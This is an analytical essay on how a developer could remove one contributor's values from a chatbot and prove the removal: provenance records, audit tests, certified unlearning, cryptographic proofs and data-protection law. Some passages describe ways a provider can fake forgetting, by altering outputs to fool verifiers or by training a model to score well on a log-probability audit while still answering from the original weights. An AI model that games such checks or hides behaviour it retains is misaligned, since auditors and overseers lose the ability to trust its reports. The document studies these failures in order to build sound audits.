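In tests with animal preferences, removing the direction STIFLE found could eliminate the preference while preserving task performance. Pushing the edit too far made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which can help identify an unknown trait. Egan and colleagues call the method a screening procedure because it always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. It might also work poorly on the hospice model, because two years of safety training would probably leave a consistent mark on every dataset too, and the direction could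 mix that training with the association's habit. The tests did not cover traits that appear only in some contexts.

The hospice developer knows what the association contributed, and Liu and colleagues' method uses such knowledge while the student is training. It measures how far the student has moved toward a known trait and adds a penalty when the movement leaves a permitted range. This reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% and slightly lowered accuracy on the main task. The developer would have to apply the method to every successor before the association withdrew, and add the contribution again separately. The method would also limit the same habit if it came from the nurses' college, because it restricts movement toward a trait regardless of the source.

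More general restrictions on training can weaken or strengthen transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less transfer when training penalizes departures from the base model's predictions, with the penalty strongest early on and then fading. But Feng and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the weights made transfer stronger. So a developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its base model will prevent it from picking up the teacher's traits.

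### Finding the descendants

Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and training data come from. For a withdrawal, the developer would need records of every step through which one model could influence another:

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Training run | The starting weights and every dataset |
| Synthetic answer | The model version that wrote it, and the adapters, vectors and contributed texts in use |
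| Filtering or ranking | The model that selected or scored the data |
| Merge | The parent models and their proportions |
| User conversation | The model version that replied, and any later training on the conversation |
| Release | The weights released, and known recipients |

The developer could then start from the association's conversations and follow the links to every later model. If one link is missing, for instance because nobody recorded which model ranked a successor's data, the developer could miss a whole branch of later models. The records show only which models the conversations could have influenced. Vo and colleagues note that models often learn from many sources, and that nobody knows whether mixing those sources makes hidden traits fade or reinforce one another.

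Outside companies have no obligation to share their records, but watermarks could supply some of the missing information. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's word choices. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes proposals to use watermarks to find synthetic data and filter it out. Vo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a student model trained on watermarked text retained a faint trace of the watermark that a purpose-built test could detect. Such a test could show that a model is a likely descendant, but not whether it had learned the association's habit.

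### Why released weights can't be recalled

Published weights are files of numbers that anyone can copy and run without an internet connection. A remote off switch would have to be in the software that loads them, and anyone who has the weights can use other software. Encryption doesn't solve this, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The developer could allow the model to run only on sealed hardware that the developer controls, but that would not be releasing the weights in the usual sense.

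A license can require users to delete the model on request, but the developer has to find those users and has no technical way to confirm that they have deleted every copy. Publishing a corrected version leaves the old files in place and may make the contribution easier to isolate, since anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other. If the only change was removing a merged adapter, the difference is that adapter's weight update, BA, apart from rounding.

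A contributor who wants to be able to withdraw a contribution later can ask the developer to publish only the base model and keep the adapter, vector or handbook on its own servers. The developer can then remove the contribution from the service it runs, although outsiders could by then have trained their own models on the service's answers.

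## Testing for residual effects

Once the hospice developer says it has removed the association's conversations, the association needs some way to check. The possible evidence, from strongest to weakest, is:

| Evidence | Access needed | Residual effects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching file hashes and a build record | Deployed files, saved originals and training logs | Copies elsewhere, and uses of the contribution that nobody recorded |
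| Comparison with a twin trained without the contribution | Both models, and compute to train the twin | Effects on untested prompts, or smaller than the variation between training runs |
| Tests of internal activations | Activations from the edited model and usually the original | Overshoot, and effects on untested prompts |
| Speed of relearning | Permission to train a copy of the weights, and the contributed material | Side effects on other subjects |
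| Behavioral tests | Permission to send prompts | Suppressed behavior, rare behavior, and effects on untested prompts |

The ranking reflects how much a good result rules out. Matching hashes rule out any difference between two files, while good behavior rules out only effects that appear often enough to be detected on the prompts tested. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts can't show that removal was exact.

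### File hashes and build records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. If the developer publishes the hash of the base model before attaching the association's adapter, an auditor can hash the deployed weights after the withdrawal and compare the two. If the hashes match, the deployed weights are identical to the base model's and contain nothing from the association that the base model didn't already contain.

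The build record has to show that the base model was free of the contribution. For every training run, it lists the starting weights, datasets, code and settings, each with a hash. The auditor checks the inputs for the association's conversations and for answers generated by a model that had learned from them. Prompts, caches and search indexes need separate checks because the hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

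Hashes don't help with a model that the developer has edited to approximate removal, because there is no file it should match. Even two honest attempts to train base+S can produce different files, since processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A mismatch also doesn't show how large the difference is. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes work on making training predictable enough for an auditor to replay. That would make hashes useful again, but the auditor would need the training data and enough compute to repeat the run.

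### Comparison with a twin model

A twin is the counterfactual model, base+S, once a developer has trained it. A developer that has trained a full-size twin can deploy it and discard the edited model, so comparing the two is most useful for testing a removal method on small models before relying on it for a large one.

One twin is not enough, because random choices in training make twins differ. Suppose three small twins, trained with different random seeds, ask about the patient's wishes first in 69%, 71% and 73% of answers, which gives an average of 71% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% range for another twin is 71% plus or minus 10 points. The range is this wide because three models give a poor estimate of the spread. An edited model at 80% would fall inside it even though it had kept about half of the association's effect. With ten twins and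 the same average and standard deviation, the range shrinks to plus or minus 4.7 points, and 80% is clearly outside it.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) turns repeated training into a formal audit. It uses a definition from privacy research in which a number ε limits how well anyone can distinguish an unlearned model from one trained only on the remaining data. In its simplest form, the definition requires that, for any test, the probability of a given result on one kind of model is at most e^ε times its probability on the other.

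Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of models that never saw the hospice conversations. If ε is 0.1, the test can flag at most 5.5% of models that learned them and then unlearned them. If it flags 60% of them, then, allowing for sampling error, ε must be at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5, and the developer's claim is false.

In each run of their audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained a model on about half of a set of candidate batches, then unlearned those batches. An auditor then tried to guess from the resulting model which batches it had been trained on. Methods with a mathematical guarantee gave very small lower bounds on ε. Methods without one, such as gradient ascent on the unwanted data or further training on the rest, often gave bounds above 50 or 60. A guarantee with ε that large is too loose to be useful, since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹.

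The audit can disprove a claim but can't confirm it, because a small lower bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also evaluates a method over many runs, in this case on image classifiers and Shakespeare's text. The hospice developer could use it to reject a bad method, but a method that passed could still fail on the deployed chatbot.

### Activation patching

An edited model can stop showing what it learned even though its activations still contain that information. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests for this by replacing another model's activations at a chosen layer with those of the edited model, then letting the other model finish the computation. If it can still produce the supposedly forgotten answer, the edited model's activations must have contained the information needed to produce it.

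The method uses the original model, the edited model and a twin, and has two stages:

1. Insert the twin's activations into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the forgotten answer falls. Call this Δ₁. Keep only the layers where it exceeds 0.05.
2. Insert the edited model's activations instead, and call the fall Δ₂.

The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1, gives the depth of removal at that layer. The final score is the average of these ratios over layers, weighted by Δ₁. In one example, a model trained to answer "I don't know" was supposed to have forgotten that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At one layer, the twin's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 (Δ₁) and the edited model's lowered it by 0.299 (Δ₂), a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the fact was still recoverable. A simpler technique that reads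 each layer's activations directly gave a score of 0.801, because unlearning had changed the form of the activations without removing the information.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures of unlearning. Activation patching was the best at distinguishing 30 models that had trained on the facts from 30 that had not, scoring 0.971, where 0.5 is chance. It also came first in a combined test of whether the measures stayed stable when 150 unlearned models were compressed or briefly retrained. A developer without a twin can run only the second stage. That stage alone ranked the 150 models almost identically, but no score on it marks full removal, so the developer can tell which of two methods removes more but not whether either removes enough.

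The method would need changes to measure the association's habit, because Lee and colleagues tested names, titles and other short answers, while the habit is a choice between two acceptable ways to begin an answer. A developer could instead subtract the log-probability of opening with treatments from that of opening with the patient's wishes. But capping each ratio at 1 hides overshoot, so a chatbot that asked about the patient's wishes in 40% of answers could get the same perfect score as one that asked in 70%. For a revoked value, the developer should also report the uncapped ratio.

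### Speed of relearning

The relearning test researchers have used on facts could also reveal a leftover habit. Suppose the edited chatbot needs 200 hospice conversations to go from 70% back to 85%, and the twin needs 600. This would suggest that the edited chatbot kept a hidden part of the habit, even though both models started at the same rate. The auditor should also teach both models an unrelated habit, in case the edited model now learns everything faster.

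The developer has to run this test before deleting the association's conversations, on a copy of the model that it then destroys. The test may miss side effects. For example, a chatbot could relearn the habit at the normal speed and still be unusually deferential about pensions.

### How many prompts a behavioral test needs

Some contributed behaviors should disappear completely. Suppose the association's conversations often recommended its own leaflet, which base+S would never mention. If the edited chatbot doesn't mention it in 300 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit p on the true rate satisfies

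(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. In a service with a million relevant conversations a month, that still allows about 10,000 mentions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no mention.

Most effects of a contributed value should return to some rate other than zero, so the auditor has to compare two models. To detect a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

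n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. Suppose the twin questions a user's financial plan in 11% of answers, and the edited model, still slightly too deferential, does so in 10%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.09)/0.0001, or about 14,700 prompts per model. Halving the difference to half a point roughly quadruples the number.

A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence of removal. With 100 answers from each of two models whose true rates are 70% and 80%, a standard test would miss the difference about six times in ten. The developer and the association should instead agree on a tolerance in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within it. If the tolerance is 3 percentage points and both models have a true rate of 70%, each model needs about 4,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a 90% interval.

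These numbers assume independent prompts. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so ten answers to each of 300 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 3,000 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.2, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1,070, independent answers. Answers to 300 rewordings of one question about chemotherapy would also be correlated.

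### Why values need broad prompt sets

A contributed value can change answers on subjects far from its own, so the prompt set should go beyond end-of-life care to other medical decisions, family disputes, money, and seemingly unrelated subjects such as programming.

A narrow set of test questions can mislead an auditor. In Lee and colleagues' results, one model trained to answer "I don't know" had an average removal score of 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answers. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten. The auditor should also vary the system prompt, since the owl preference that passed between models sometimes appeared only under a particular prompt.

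Testing more subjects increases the chance of false alarms. With 20 independent subjects and a 5% significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 corrects for this, but detecting a change from 70% to 75% then takes about 2,400 prompts per subject instead of 1,250, or nearly 48,000 per model. An approach that takes fewer prompts is to screen every subject with 1,250, then use new prompts to retest any that look suspicious.

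### When the provider controls the outputs

Behavioral tests are also reliable only if the replies reflect what the model has learned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested whether this holds for image classifiers. They altered a classifier's outputs so that it seemed to have forgotten certain images, without changing how it processed those images internally. Three kinds of output-based verifier accepted the apparent forgetting as real 97.0% of the time for whole categories of images and 97.7% for individual images.

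Their own verifier instead compares internal representations in the original and unlearned models. It checks which units an image activates, how far the image's representation has moved, whether the same images are still most similar to it, and how closely it still resembles others of its class. It accepts a claim only if at least two of these four measures changed more for the forgotten images than for comparable images the model was supposed to keep. It was correct in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the false claims that relied on altered outputs.

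The verifier was less reliable when a provider had removed only some of the requested images. When the provider had removed three-quarters of them, the verifier still accepted the claim in 84% of cases for categories and 65% for individual images. A developer that retrained without 3,750 of the 5,000 hospice conversations might pass a similar test.

The verifier also tests for change, but a correct removal may change very little. If the nurses' college has taught the same habit, the counterfactual chatbot should process end-of-life questions much as the original did, and such a test might reject an honest withdrawal. Finally, Zhou and colleagues assume that the software running the models reports their activations faithfully. An auditor who can't trust the provider's outputs has little reason to trust the activations it supplies, and would need to run the models independently.

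### Audit scores computed by the provider

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a provider could offer someone who has requested deletion. They scored eleven unlearning methods for language models on four criteria:

| Criterion | What a successful method does | Methods that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Stops the model from giving the removed facts | 7 |
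| Retention | Keeps the other facts | 1 |
| Leakage | Prevents outsiders from telling which questions concern removed data | 4 |
| Auditability | Lets the provider separate removed data from kept data by comparing the models | 8 |

No method passed all four tests. Making a model forget can conflict with preventing leakage, because a model that suddenly refuses or rambles when asked about one person reveals that someone requested a deletion.

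The auditability score is based on the *log-probability gap*. For each token of an answer, the provider subtracts the unlearned model's log-probability from the original model's, then averages over the tokens. For example, the original model might give the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, while the unlearned model gives them 0.05 and 0.4. The differences are ln(10) = 2.30 and ln(2) = 0.69, so the gap is about 1.50. Auditability is the probability that a randomly chosen removed answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 1 means every removed answer has a larger gap than every kept one.

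This gives a contributor only weak evidence, because the provider holds both models and computes the score, and the association can't repeat the calculation. The provider can also choose which statistic to report. Tiwary and colleagues calculated four statistics and reported the best one for each method, although one method scored 1.0 on three and 0.0 on the fourth.

A provider can also train the model to score well on the audit. Tiwary and colleagues do this openly, with an extra training stage that widens the gap on removed data until it reaches 6. At a gap of 6, the unlearned model gives each token a probability about 400 times lower than the original did, on average. Correctly removing the association's habit would lower the probability of opening with the patient's wishes from 0.9 to about 0.7. If that choice depended on a single token, the gap would be only 0.25. A gap of 6 would lower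 the probability to 0.002, which would severely overshoot the correct result but still improve the audit score.

To keep the altered behavior from leaking, their full system drafts replies with the original model and uses the unlearned model only to decide which drafts to reject. Its average audit scores were above 0.99 in their main tests. But if a hospice association received such a score, the chatbot's replies would still come from the weights trained on the association's conversations, so the method counts as suppression under the definitions used here.

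### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data or weights. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that ties it to specific weights or data without disclosing them. The auditor then checks the proof against the commitment, and can draw conclusions only about the computation that the proof covers.

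In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. A proof then shows that the committed model gets the claimed score on those texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the main operations on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. At 50 seconds each, proofs for 4,000 prompts would take one processor about 2.3 days.

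This prevents a developer from substituting another model during the test, but it doesn't prove how the developer trained the model. The score measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, so to test the association's habit, the auditor would have to supply alternative openings and compare their probabilities. Showing that the service still uses the committed weights after the test requires further proofs covering its replies.

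Proving the training itself takes far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image network with about 10 million weights, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Proving adapter training takes less work because most weights stay frozen. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends these proofs to models with up to 13 billion weights, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. Such a proof could show that a replacement adapter was trained on an approved dataset, but not that the frozen weights were free of the association's influence.

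*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer prove that it retrained a model without the withdrawn data. The method attaches a hidden bit to each piece of training data, and changing the bit excludes that piece from retraining. Wang and colleagues point out that proving the computation was correct is not enough, because a dishonest developer could choose batches of other data that produce nearly the same updates as the withdrawn data. Their method therefore makes the developer select batches using randomness that others can check.

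Random selection does not help if near-copies of the withdrawn data remain in the dataset. A proof of retraining would still be valid if the hospice developer's data included rewritten hospice conversations or answers written by the hospice-trained model. Wang and colleagues propose that the developer also prove how similar each remaining example's update is to the withdrawn example's, and flag examples above a threshold. This check might catch close rewordings, but it would probably miss a habit spread thinly over thousands of answers on other subjects.

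None of these systems yet offers a practical way to prove that a large chatbot has lost a contributed value. They are more useful for parts of the problem, such as locking the weights before a test.

### A test protocol for the hospice association

Suppose the developer trained the conversations into shared weights and plans to edit the deployed model instead of retraining it. The tests should start before the association contributes anything:

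| Stage | What the parties do |
|---|---|
| Before training | The developer saves and hashes the base model. The association writes 5,500 conversations and withholds 500 chosen at random. Both agree on a tolerance of 3 points. |
| Rehearsal | The developer applies its removal method to a small model and compares the result with ten small twins. |
| Commitment | The developer removes the contribution and publishes a hash of the edited weights. Only then does an independent auditor choose the prompts. |
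| Behavior | The auditor sends 4,000 prompts on end-of-life care and 1,250 on each of 20 other subjects, and retests suspicious subjects with new prompts. |
| Internal tests | The auditor runs activation patching and relearning tests on a copy of the edited model. |
| Cleanup | The developer deletes the conversations and the test copies, and the auditor checks caches, indexes and build records. |
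| Follow-up | The auditor repeats the behavioral tests after the next major training run. |

The 500 withheld conversations allow a test that doesn't need a twin. The association chose them at random, so a model with no trace of the 5,000 contributed conversations should predict both groups equally well. If the edited model predicts the contributed ones better, it has kept some information from their text. It could pass this test and still have the habit, so the behavioral tests are also needed.

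The weakest point is the target for the full-size model, which has no twin. The developer can estimate this target from the base model's rate and the effect of safety training on the small twins. If the base model asks about the patient's wishes first in 70% of answers, and safety training raised the rate by 1 percentage point in the small twins, the target is 71%. Safety training may affect a large model differently, so the parties should widen the tolerance. The base model can also roughly stand in for the twin in the activation and relearning tests.

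People should grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, to check the automatic grader used for the rest. Xu and colleagues give a sensible rule for combining the results: a failed inspection rules out a pass, and a missing test leaves the claim unsupported. For example, if the developer refuses access to the weights, the auditor can report that the chatbot's behavior matched the target but not that the developer removed the contribution.

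## Which reversibility guarantees are credible

Few contributors can run such tests themselves, so most will have to decide whether to believe a promise. A promise that a contribution can come out again usually rests on an argument with four premises:

1. *Containment*: the contribution is in one removable part of the system.
2. *Isolation*: no other part of the system has learned from it, either by training alongside it or by training on its answers.
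3. *Disuse*: the deployed system no longer uses that part.
4. *No descendants*: nobody has a copy of that part, and no other model has learned from it.

If all four are true, the contribution no longer influences the model's computations. Otherwise, the developer needs a different argument. For example, retraining from the base model without the hospice conversations removes their influence, even though fine-tuning never confined it to one part of the model.

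| Medium | Containment | Isolation | Disuse | No descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | False | False after any further training | True only if the developer replaces the weights | False if it published the weights |
| Adapter | True, unless the developer merged it or trained other weights with it | True if all later training ran without it | True after detachment, with caches cleared | False if it published the adapter or a merged model |
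| Expert module | True in FlexOlmo, false in BAR, which averages the shared layers | False if the developer tuned the router jointly | True after it deletes the expert and its router row | False if it published the full model |
| Steering vector | True at run time, false if written into the weights | True if all later training ran with the vector off | True for new conversations, with caches cleared | False if it published the vector or the edited weights |
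| Retrieved text | True until an agent writes notes based on it | True if the developer kept the text and its answers out of training | True after it cleans the index and caches | False if notes, logs or outside copies remain |

In every row, the last premise is also false if anyone has trained another model on the system's answers.

Containment depends on a decision made before training, so a developer can't add it when a contributor leaves. Isolation is easier to break by accident, because developers naturally do safety training on the system that users will talk to. A developer can usually show disuse with file hashes and server logs, but it can vouch for the absence of descendants only among its own models.

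### Grades of guarantee

The strongest grade of guarantee is *exact by construction*, which means that no computation that produced the deployed system used the contribution. The system therefore matches one built without it. The build record is the evidence, and nobody has to estimate the size of any leftover effect.

A *statistically bounded* guarantee allows a difference but limits how well anyone can detect it. It uses the same ε as the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, plus a second number, δ. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one, which in the hospice case is base+S. For every set T of possible models, the full definition requires

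Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

and the same inequality with U and R exchanged. The number δ, usually tiny, allows for rare cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that the definition limits even an adversary with unlimited computing power. If U and R are equally likely and δ is negligible, the best possible guesser identifies the model correctly 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. A contributor should therefore ask for the value of ε, because a guarantee can be called "certified" and still be very weak.

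*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a recipe for such a guarantee. The developer estimates the weights that retraining would produce, proves that the estimate is within a distance Δ of them, and adds random noise to every weight. The noise needs a standard deviation of at least

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times Δ. The total length of the noise would be nearly 870,000 times Δ for a model with 8 billion weights and about 2,500 times Δ for an adapter with 65,536 weights. The method therefore suits a small trainable part much better than a whole chatbot.

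Proving the value of Δ is the harder step. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) describes one way to estimate the retrained weights, a single Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move close to where retraining would end. Bounding the remaining error requires assumptions about the loss that are hard to justify for a language model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a cruder baseline that clips the weights to a fixed range and then adds noise. This gives a bound without any analysis of the training, but the noise has to cover the whole permitted range, however small the contribution was.

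Differential privacy, a way of training that hides whether particular data took part, satisfies the definition without any removal step. But training that hid the association's participation with a small ε would also have prevented the model from learning the value it contributed. If the hospice conversations cut the share of answers that don't open with the patient's wishes from 30% to 10%, the definition requires 0.30 ≤ e^ε · 0.10 + δ. That makes ε at least about 1.1 based on a single answer, and far larger if someone can collect hundreds of answers from the same model. The model can still learn the habit if training hides each conversation separately, but the bound for all 5,000 together is then up to 5,000 times as large.

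An *approximate guarantee with a known order of error* ranks below these. The developer can prove how quickly the error shrinks as the contribution gets smaller, as Sweeney did for process sidecars, but not how large the error is in the deployed model. Such a proof helps a developer choose between methods, but the association can't use it to work out how often the chatbot will still ask about a patient's wishes.

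Most approximate unlearning is supported only by tests, and success on one model may not carry over to another. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied models that had learned the same datasets in different orders. They prove for a simple linear model that each step of gradient ascent multiplies the gap between such models' weights by a factor above 1 in the directions that the forgotten data cover. With a factor of 1.1, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps, so the method can't bring both models to the same retrained target.

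They found the same problem in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, changing only the position of a safety dataset that taught it to refuse harmful requests. The other three stages were the same in every order, so all the orders share one counterfactual model, the one trained without the safety data. After one pass of gradient ascent on the safety data, the average log-probability of refusing fell by 14.9 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model that had learned those data first and by 2.9 in the one that had learned them last. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the version that had learned the safety data last forgot them least.

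Refusal resembles a contributed value more than most of what unlearning researchers try to remove. The model went through two more years of training after the hospice conversations, so a rehearsal of their removal has to repeat those later stages before removing them. Yu and colleagues' result covers methods that use only the data to be forgotten. They leave open whether methods that also use retained data can avoid the problem.

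The lowest grade is *best effort*. The developer promises to do something, such as asking everyone who downloaded the weights to delete them, but can't promise the result.

| Medium | Conditions | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | The developer retrains without the contribution or anything derived from it | Exact |
| | It edits the weights, proves a bound on the distance and adds noise | Statistically bounded |
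| | It subtracts a small update and corrects for later training | Known order of error |
| | It uses gradient ascent, NPO or a similar method | Tests only |
| Adapter | All later training ran without the adapter | Exact |
| | The developer merged it and subtracts it, with no training in between | Known order of error, from rounding |
| | Later training ran with the adapter attached | Tests only |
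| Expert module | FlexOlmo without joint router tuning | Exact |
| | BAR, if the developer averages the other contributors' shared layers again and retrains the router | Exact, apart from random variation |
| | BAR or GRAM, if the developer only deletes the module | Tests only |
| Steering vector | The developer used it only at run time and trained nothing with it on | Exact for new conversations |
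| | It wrote the vector into the weights and trained further | Tests only |
| Retrieved text | The developer deletes every copy and rebuilds indexes, summaries and notes without it | Exact for new conversations |
| | Notes based on the text remain | Tests only |
| Any medium | Outsiders have copies or have trained on the answers | Best effort |

### Choices made after seeing the contribution

Even an exact removal doesn't undo decisions the developer made because of the contribution. Suppose its staff read the hospice conversations, saw that they covered chemotherapy well, and canceled a plan to commission similar material from oncologists. When the association leaves, the chatbot has neither the conversations nor the oncologists' material, which it would have had if the association had never taken part.

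This is correct under Murata and colleagues' definition of exact removal, which holds the training procedure and the other contributors' data fixed. That is a limitation, but no developer can reconstruct the decisions it would have made if the contributor had never taken part. A credible promise should therefore refer to the recorded procedure and the remaining data, and avoid the phrase "as if you had never taken part".

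Choices among training settings are easier to deal with. If a developer tried 16 settings and kept the one that worked best with the hospice data, the choice carries at most 4 bits of information about those data. That is far too little to store a conversation, but the choice can still change behavior noticeably, for instance if the chosen setting gives every contributor's material more weight. The developer can choose its settings with the contribution detached, or repeat the choice after the withdrawal. Decisions about which data to commission have no such limit on the information they carry, so the developer should log them.

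One departure can also lead to another. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* notes that its definition supports non-adaptive sequences of removals. If the nurses' college leaves because it dislikes how the chatbot behaves without the association, its request depends on the result of the association's removal, and a guarantee for non-adaptive requests may not cover it.

### Interactions between contributions

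Removing one contribution can change what another does. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) applied several kinds of changes to the same model, such as editing facts, unlearning hazardous knowledge and compressing the weights. They tested 417 combinations, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared the results of applying the changes in different orders. They call the difference in score between two orders *order sensitivity*.

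One study measured how well factual edits worked in a model that also underwent unlearning. When the edits were made with a low-rank adapter and the unlearning used gradient ascent, order sensitivity was 1.0, the maximum, so the edits worked fully in one order and not at all in the other. With gradient difference, which also trains on data the model should retain, order sensitivity was between 0.40 and 0.67 for three editing methods. With RMU, it was at most 0.01. The edits concerned general knowledge and the unlearning concerned biology and hacking, so changes on different subjects can still interfere with each other.

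A general exam can miss these interactions. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined one editing method with one weight-pruning method, the order in which they applied the two made no difference to the exam score but changed edit success by 0.24. Compression also tended to weaken edits and unlearning. An auditor should therefore test the compressed model that users receive, with questions about each remaining contribution.

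None of these experiments withdrew a contributed value, but the same issue arises when one is withdrawn. Suppose that a group of surgeons also contributes. The association's material alone raises the rate of asking about the patient's wishes from 70% to 90%, the surgeons' alone lowers it to 60%, and both together make it 65%. If the association then leaves, the rate should fall from 65% to 60%, a drop of only 5 points, although its material alone added 20. The 15-point difference comes from the interaction between the two contributions.

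Counterfactual removal handles this correctly, because its target is the model with only the surgeons' material. Interactions are a problem for methods that subtract an effect measured in isolation, and such methods would take the rate to 45% here. As with merged adapters, the developer also has to test the remaining combination. With ten contributors, there are 1,024 possible combinations but only ten single departures. A developer could reasonably test those ten in advance and promise to test any other combination before deploying it.

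### Legal rights to withdraw

European law gives individuals a right that resembles revocation. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets a person withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if a developer lawfully trained a model on someone's data last year, that training remains lawful after the person withdraws consent.

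Article 17 adds a right to have personal data erased "without undue delay". ISW Legal's *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* lists grounds that include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data no longer being needed. The exceptions it lists include legal obligations, public interest and free expression. The right clearly covers a stored conversation that identifies a patient. It may also cover a model trained on the conversation, depending partly on whether the model still contains personal data.

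The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to qualify, the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, must be insignificant. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

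The EDPB says that authorities can order a developer that has processed data unlawfully to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and authorities may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The developer may also have to notify other companies that deploy the model.

In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a proposal to amend these rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow developers to use personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without consent. If a developer used someone's data on that basis, that person would have no consent to withdraw, though other rights could still apply. The proposal isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

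The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first did so in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data illegally. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo app company, covers any model "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy those models and confirm it in a sworn statement.

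In the hospice case, an order of that kind would require destroying the whole deployed chatbot, including the safety training. Such orders don't require anyone to work out what the model would have been without the data. A contributor who has only changed its mind also can't rely on one, because it is a remedy for breaking the law and the agency can choose whether to seek it.

The FTC now seems less inclined to use the remedy. Law360 reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he said no option had been ruled out. The same day, the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid over its sharing of photos and other user data with the AI company Clarifai. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, later told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on the data. Reuters'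 *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company didn't respond when asked how many models there were or how long it had used them.

These laws protect personal data, which may not include a group's values. The GDPR gives its rights to individuals, so the hospice association can't request erasure on its own behalf, though a patient named in a conversation might be able to. Erasing every name could make the model anonymous without changing its habit of asking about the patient's wishes. The association may therefore have a right to withdraw its values only if a contract grants one.

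### Terms a developer could keep

The following draft assumes that the association contributes an adapter and that the developer keeps it on its own servers:

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | The developer will not use the material for 60 days after receiving it. The association may take it back during that time. |
| Who may withdraw | The association's board may withdraw by written notice after a recorded vote. It need not give a reason. |
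| Scope | The developer will stop using the adapter in every service it runs. It will replace any of its own models that it trained with the adapter attached or on answers the adapter shaped. The replacement will follow the recorded training procedure, without the association's material. |
| Deadline | The developer will detach the adapter within 7 days, clear caches and indexes within 30, and replace affected models within 180. It will delete the original material and remaining copies of the adapter within 30 days of the final audit. |
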